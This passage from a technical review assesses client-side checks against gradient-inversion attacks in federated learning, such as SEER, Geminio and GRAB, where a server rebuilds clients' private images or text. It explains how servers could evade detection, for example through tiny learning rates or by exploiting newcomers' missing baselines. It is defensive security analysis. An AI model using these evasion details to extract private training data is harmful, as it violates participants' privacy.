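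Shan and colleagues used this to run Geminio under FedAvg. Their victim held 256 ImageNet pictures and made one pass through them in batches of eight, or 32 steps. With the query "Storage for valuables", they recovered a detailed picture of a safe. They describe a small learning rate, which the server often assigns, as the key to the attack. The attack still weakened with more local passes, but more slowly when the learning rate was small.

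The same trick might help SEER less. Batch normalization would link the pictures only within each batch of eight, so the server would receive the sum of 32 separately normalized batches. That resembles secure aggregation over 32 small clients, and SEER's success rate had already dropped to about half with four or eight clients.

But a client can see the learning rate. The rate in Shan and colleagues' example is thousands of times smaller than usual for training an image network with plain gradient descent, so small that the client's work would contribute almost nothing to an honest model. Participants could agree on a minimum rate in advance, as they already do with the architecture. They would also have to agree on the batch size and the number of local steps, because a server could otherwise ask for one step on one large batch, which is FedSGD.

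A client that enforced a fixed minimum learning rate would sometimes reject an honest server, since training often ends with low rates and fine-tuning uses them throughout. The client could instead measure how far its weights moved during training, relative to their size, and withhold the update if they hardly moved. This test would take almost no computation, but neither Wang and Li's trial run nor the three algorithms by Carletti and colleagues include it.

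Local training therefore protects a client that controls its own settings much better than one that accepts whatever the server assigns. It still seems to be inconvenient for attack designers, since *No More Guessing*, from April 2026, assumes FedSGD with the client's full dataset as a single batch.

### Batch normalization and the 37% limit

Wang and Li's other argument concerns how SEER picks out one image. Suppose the server fixes a brightness threshold in advance, and each of the B images in a batch passes it independently with probability p. The chance that exactly one image passes is

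P = B p (1 − p)^(B−1).

The server wants the p that makes this as large as possible. The derivative of P is

B (1 − p)^(B−2) (1 − Bp),

which is zero at p = 1/B. The best threshold is therefore one that a single image passes on average, and it gives

P = (1 − 1/B)^(B−1).

For a batch of 64, this is 37.1%. As B grows, it falls towards 1/e (about 36.8%), because (1 − 1/B)^B tends to 1/e. No fixed threshold can do better, however well the server knows the distribution of brightness.

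SEER exceeds this limit by targeting the brightest image in the batch, which is unique barring ties. Without batch normalization, an image's gradient depends on that image alone, so it cannot reflect whether another image in the batch is brighter. Batch normalization subtracts the batch's mean from each internal value and divides by the batch's spread. An image with a brightness of 0.6 becomes +2 in a batch with a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.05, but −2 in a batch with a mean of 0.7 and the same spread. The network can therefore treat the same image differently depending on the other images in the batch.

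Wang and Li's derivation is slightly confused here. They multiply the chances that each of the other images ranks behind the target, and say that batch normalization pushes this product towards 1. But the product is the chance that one particular image ranks first, and normalization does not change the ranking. Their conclusion still holds, because the network still needs some link between images to use the ranking. Garov and colleagues had also acknowledged that SEER relies on batch normalization to beat the 1/e limit.

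Wang and Li argued this point but did not test it by running SEER on a network with a different kind of normalization. The nearest evidence comes from Garov and colleagues, who compared two versions of SEER on CIFAR-10 batches of 128. SEER succeeded on 94% of batches when it targeted the brightest image and on 54% when it used a brightness threshold. For dark images, the figures were 81% and 62%. But both versions used a network with batch normalization, and the threshold applied to brightness values already normalized within the batch. The comparison therefore shows that the choice of target matters a great deal, but not how well SEER would work without batch normalization.

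How often this protects a client depends on the network. Wang and Li say that designers have moved since about 2016 towards layer and group normalization, which treat each example separately. They add that batch normalization suits federated learning badly, because clients with different data compute different statistics and the mismatch carries over into the merged model. Many image systems still use batch normalization, including the ResNets in nearly all the experiments on these attacks.

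The argument is also limited to SEER and does not cover trained attacks in general. Geminio raises the loss of each matching picture separately and needs no link between pictures. Shan and colleagues found it more effective on a vision transformer, a type of network that normally uses layer normalization, than on ResNet-34. They suspect that more capable architectures leak more. Carletti and colleagues tested their detection of Geminio only on ResNet-34. Replacing an old network with a modern one would therefore remove SEER's main advantage, but the client would still face Geminio, with checks that nobody has tried on the new architecture.

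### Clients without a recent model

The checks that caught SEER and Geminio compare the new model with one the client already trusts. Shan and colleagues object that the server can pick first-time clients, who have no such model. It can also select a client so rarely that its saved model is badly out of date. Garov and colleagues raise a related doubt about tracking losses from round to round. A single client's losses are noisy even when the federation's loss falls steadily, and an attacker may need only one round.

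Carletti and colleagues propose a substitute for the missing baseline: a new client compares the received model with a randomly initialised one, or with a standard pre-trained model that anyone can download. They tested this as part of an experiment in which the server selected 30% of clients in each round. The experiment used Tiny ImageNet and the two trained attacks. These are the areas under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect:

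| Attack | 10 clients | 100 clients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SEER | 0.989 | 0.999 |
| Geminio | 0.991 | 0.999 |

If detection was nearly perfect at every setting, as it was when all clients took part, an area of 0.989 means that false alarms began at a rate of roughly 1% to 2%. This good result answers the worry about slightly stale baselines. At 30% participation, a client waits about three rounds between turns on average, and goes ten rounds without a turn only 3% of the time. The experiment provides little evidence about much older baselines. For example, in a network of 10,000 phones that selects 100 per round, the average phone's baseline would be 100 rounds old.

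It provides even less evidence about first-time clients. The first attack came at round 2 and the next at round 40 or later. The chance that a client has missed all 39 earlier rounds is 0.7³⁹, or about one in a million, so in practice only the attack at round 2 could have reached a first-time client. An honest model is still almost untrained then and closely resembles a random baseline. Shan and colleagues' objection, however, concerns a client that joins when the model is already good.

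Such a client could easily get a false alarm from the gradient check, which rejects a model if the average gradient has fallen by more than 90%. On handwritten digits, a random model gives the true label a probability of about 0.1, so the gradient at the output has size 0.9. An honest, well-trained model might give the true label 0.98 on average, which reduces the size to 0.02. That is a fall of about 98%, so the client would reject the model. On Tiny ImageNet, which is much harder, an honest model might give the true label only 0.4 on average. The size would then fall from 0.995 to 0.6, and the client would accept the model. These numbers are only a guide, because the full gradient also depends on the deeper layers. Carletti and colleagues tested the substitute baseline on Tiny ImageNet, where this problem is less likely to appear.

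The loss check has a different weakness with a random baseline. A random model has nearly the same loss on every picture, about 5.3 with Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes. Any trained model does well on some pictures and badly on others, so the relative spread of its losses is many times the random model's, far above the limit of 1.5 times. Almost every trained model, honest or not, will trigger this alarm, which is one of the two needed for rejection. If the random model's losses have a standard deviation of 0.2, the second alarm is triggered when more than a tenth of the new losses exceed 5.9. A loss that high means the model gave the true label a probability below 0.3%. An honest model could well produce that many high losses for a client with unusual pictures.

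Carletti and colleagues argue that neither a random nor a public model will behave like a tampered one. This is probably true, but the client also needs to know that an honest model won't look tampered when compared with the substitute, and they give no separate result for that. Downloading a pre-trained model only partly helps, because its final layer usually covers a different set of classes. The client has to replace that layer with a random one, so the losses again start near those of random guessing.

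A better baseline for a newcomer would be an earlier version of the shared model from another participant rather than the server. Without one, the client can still run the weight checks, which don't require earlier versions. The first round of a federation is easier, because participants often know the starting model in advance and can check that they received it unchanged.

### The burden of false alarms

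Over a long training run, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a client takes part in 200 rounds, the server attacks it in one of them, and the check always detects the attack. With a false-alarm rate f, the client expects 199f false alarms and one real one, so the share of alarms that are real is 1/(1 + 199f). The table applies this formula to four of the rates that Carletti and colleagues reported.

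| False-alarm rate | False alarms in 200 rounds | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.339 (worst case, standard thresholds) | 68 | 1.5% |
| 0.228 (worst case with evenly distributed data) | 45 | 2% |
| 0.041 (worst case after switching to conservative thresholds) | 8 | 11% |
| 0.001 (typical with 100 clients) | 0.2 | 83% |

At the top of the table an alarm carries almost no information. At the bottom it is strong evidence.

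An attack that needs many rounds is easier to confirm. If the server attacked in 10 of the 200 rounds, more than half of the alarms would be real even at a false-alarm rate of 0.041. SEER and Geminio need only one round, so they are harder to confirm.

The effect of false alarms also depends on whether one client's alarm stops the round for the others. With 10 clients and a false-alarm rate of 0.041, the chance of at least one false alarm in an honest round is 1 − 0.959¹⁰, or 34%, if the alarms are independent. If any alarm cancels the round for everyone, the federation loses about a third of its honest rounds. If only the client that raised the alarm sits out, training continues without the clients whose data the shared model fits worst, so the model learns less from them and may fit their data even worse later.

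A refusal can also make the next refusal more likely. A client that refuses an honest model does no training, so it keeps its old baseline while the shared model keeps changing. If an honest change was large enough to set off the check once, the next model will probably set it off too, and the client could end up refusing every model for the rest of the run. Carletti and colleagues don't say whether this contributed to their worst results. A simple fix would be to replace the baseline after several alarms in a row, but a patient attacker could exploit that.

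### Running time

Carletti and colleagues timed their checks on an A100, a data-centre GPU, using Tiny ImageNet and local batches of 64. The times are in seconds per round:

| Check | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | Small network with large fully connected layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights (Algorithm 1) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 2.1 |
| Losses (Algorithm 2) | 1.4 | 3.1 | 13.8 |
| Gradients (Algorithm 3) | 10.5 | 18.9 | 16.1 |
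| Total | 12.1 | 22.1 | 32.1 |

For a hospital with its own server, these times hardly matter. Even 200 rounds with ResNet-34 would add only about 74 minutes in total.

Carletti and colleagues did not time the checks on a phone. If a phone were 20 times slower than the A100, all three would take about four minutes per round for ResNet-18 and more than seven for ResNet-34, and a real phone is probably slower than that. The loss and gradient checks also run both models on the client's whole dataset, so they take longer the more photographs the phone holds. These times would be acceptable for a phone that trains overnight while charging, but too long for one that has to reply within a minute or two.

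Storing a separate gradient for each example can also take a lot of memory. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so one example's gradient takes up about 44 megabytes at the usual 32-bit precision, and holding the gradients of 64 examples would take 2.8 gigabytes. The client needs only the length of each gradient, so it can process the examples one at a time, but this loses much of the speed of processing them together.

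A client can avoid some of this work by storing its losses and gradient norms at the end of each round. It then doesn't need to run the old model again unless its data have changed. This would roughly halve the time for the two slower checks. The client could also check only a random sample of its data, but it might miss the one picture that an attack like Geminio targets. The check on the weights is the obvious minimum for a phone, since it is fast on most networks and uses no data.

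### After an alarm

In all three proposals, a client whose check raises an alarm stays out of training. Wang and Li have it withhold its update for that round, and Garov and colleagues let it opt out of the current round or future ones. Skipping one round does little harm. If the alarm is real, it does none, because in Geminio's design the server discards the victim's update and trains the shared model on the other clients' updates.

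The share of alarms that are real should guide how strongly a client reacts. When 11% are real, there are about eight false alarms for each real one, so skipping the round makes sense if a leak would be more than eight times as bad as losing one round's contribution. A leak of medical records surely would be. A client should have much stronger evidence than one such alarm before leaving the federation or accusing the operator.

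Carletti and colleagues' Algorithm 1 has the client stop training and "notify the server". This is reasonable if the server is honest and another participant has corrupted the model, because the operator can then investigate. If the server is the attacker, it learns from the notice that the client runs a check and that this model failed. Over many rounds and clients, these notices would help the attacker learn which models pass. A client would do better to keep a copy of the suspicious model and send it to the other participants or an independent auditor. If the server has to sign every model it sends, the copy also proves where the model came from.

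A client's refusal to reply can itself reveal something about its data. A better-disguised version of Geminio could behave normally unless a client held a picture matching the query "any weapon?". Clients with such a picture would see unusual losses and drop out, while the others would reply as usual. The server would get no picture, but it would learn which clients probably have one. The published Geminio models apparently set off the alarm whether or not the victim had a matching picture, so the server would have learned little from a refusal. The check on the weights avoids this problem because its result doesn't depend on private data.

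Instead of refusing to send an update in a suspicious round, a client could add enough noise to the update to satisfy differential privacy. This would reduce the model's accuracy less than having every client add noise in every round. To keep the formal guarantee, the client would also have to account for what its decision to add noise reveals about its data.

All these responses assume that the client controls its own software, as a hospital usually does. But a phone often runs an app written by the company that operates the server, and a company willing to tamper with the model could also leave out the check. Client-side checks are therefore most credible where the participants are separate institutions, or where an outside party supplies the client software.

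### Language models and fine-tuning

Carletti and colleagues, and Wang and Li, tested their checks only on images. In *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2024) say it is unclear how stealthy Decepticons, the active attack on text models, is, and note that its designers did not evaluate it against active detection.

Feng and colleagues' own attack, GRAB, is passive, so inspecting the received model would not reveal it, and a text client that relies on detection alone would have no protection. GRAB alternates between searching for the words in a batch and for their order. It also estimates the effect of dropout, a common training technique that disturbs the gradient by switching off random neurons at each step. In their tests, GRAB recovered up to 92.9% of the private text. With dropout active and the embedding layer (which turns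 words into numbers) frozen, it beat the best earlier method by up to 48.5 percentage points.

Fine-tuning does give the client one advantage. Feng and colleagues point out that people who train a language model in practice usually adapt a published one. A client that joins late can therefore download the original and compare it with the model it receives. If the participants have agreed to freeze some layers, those layers should match the original exactly, and any difference is proof that something is wrong. The attention weights that Decepticons rewrites should also stand out against the published model. This comparison would be much more reliable than one with a random network, though it still needs a test.

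The loss checks would need more adjustment. A client would have to switch off dropout while running them, because dropout makes the same model give different losses each time. It would also have to decide what counts as one example. In a passage of 200 words where 199 have a loss of 0.5 and one has a loss of 10, the average is about 0.55, so a check on whole passages would miss the high-loss word. Checking every word separately would catch it, but could also flag names and account numbers, which are hard to predict and have high losses even under models from an honest server.
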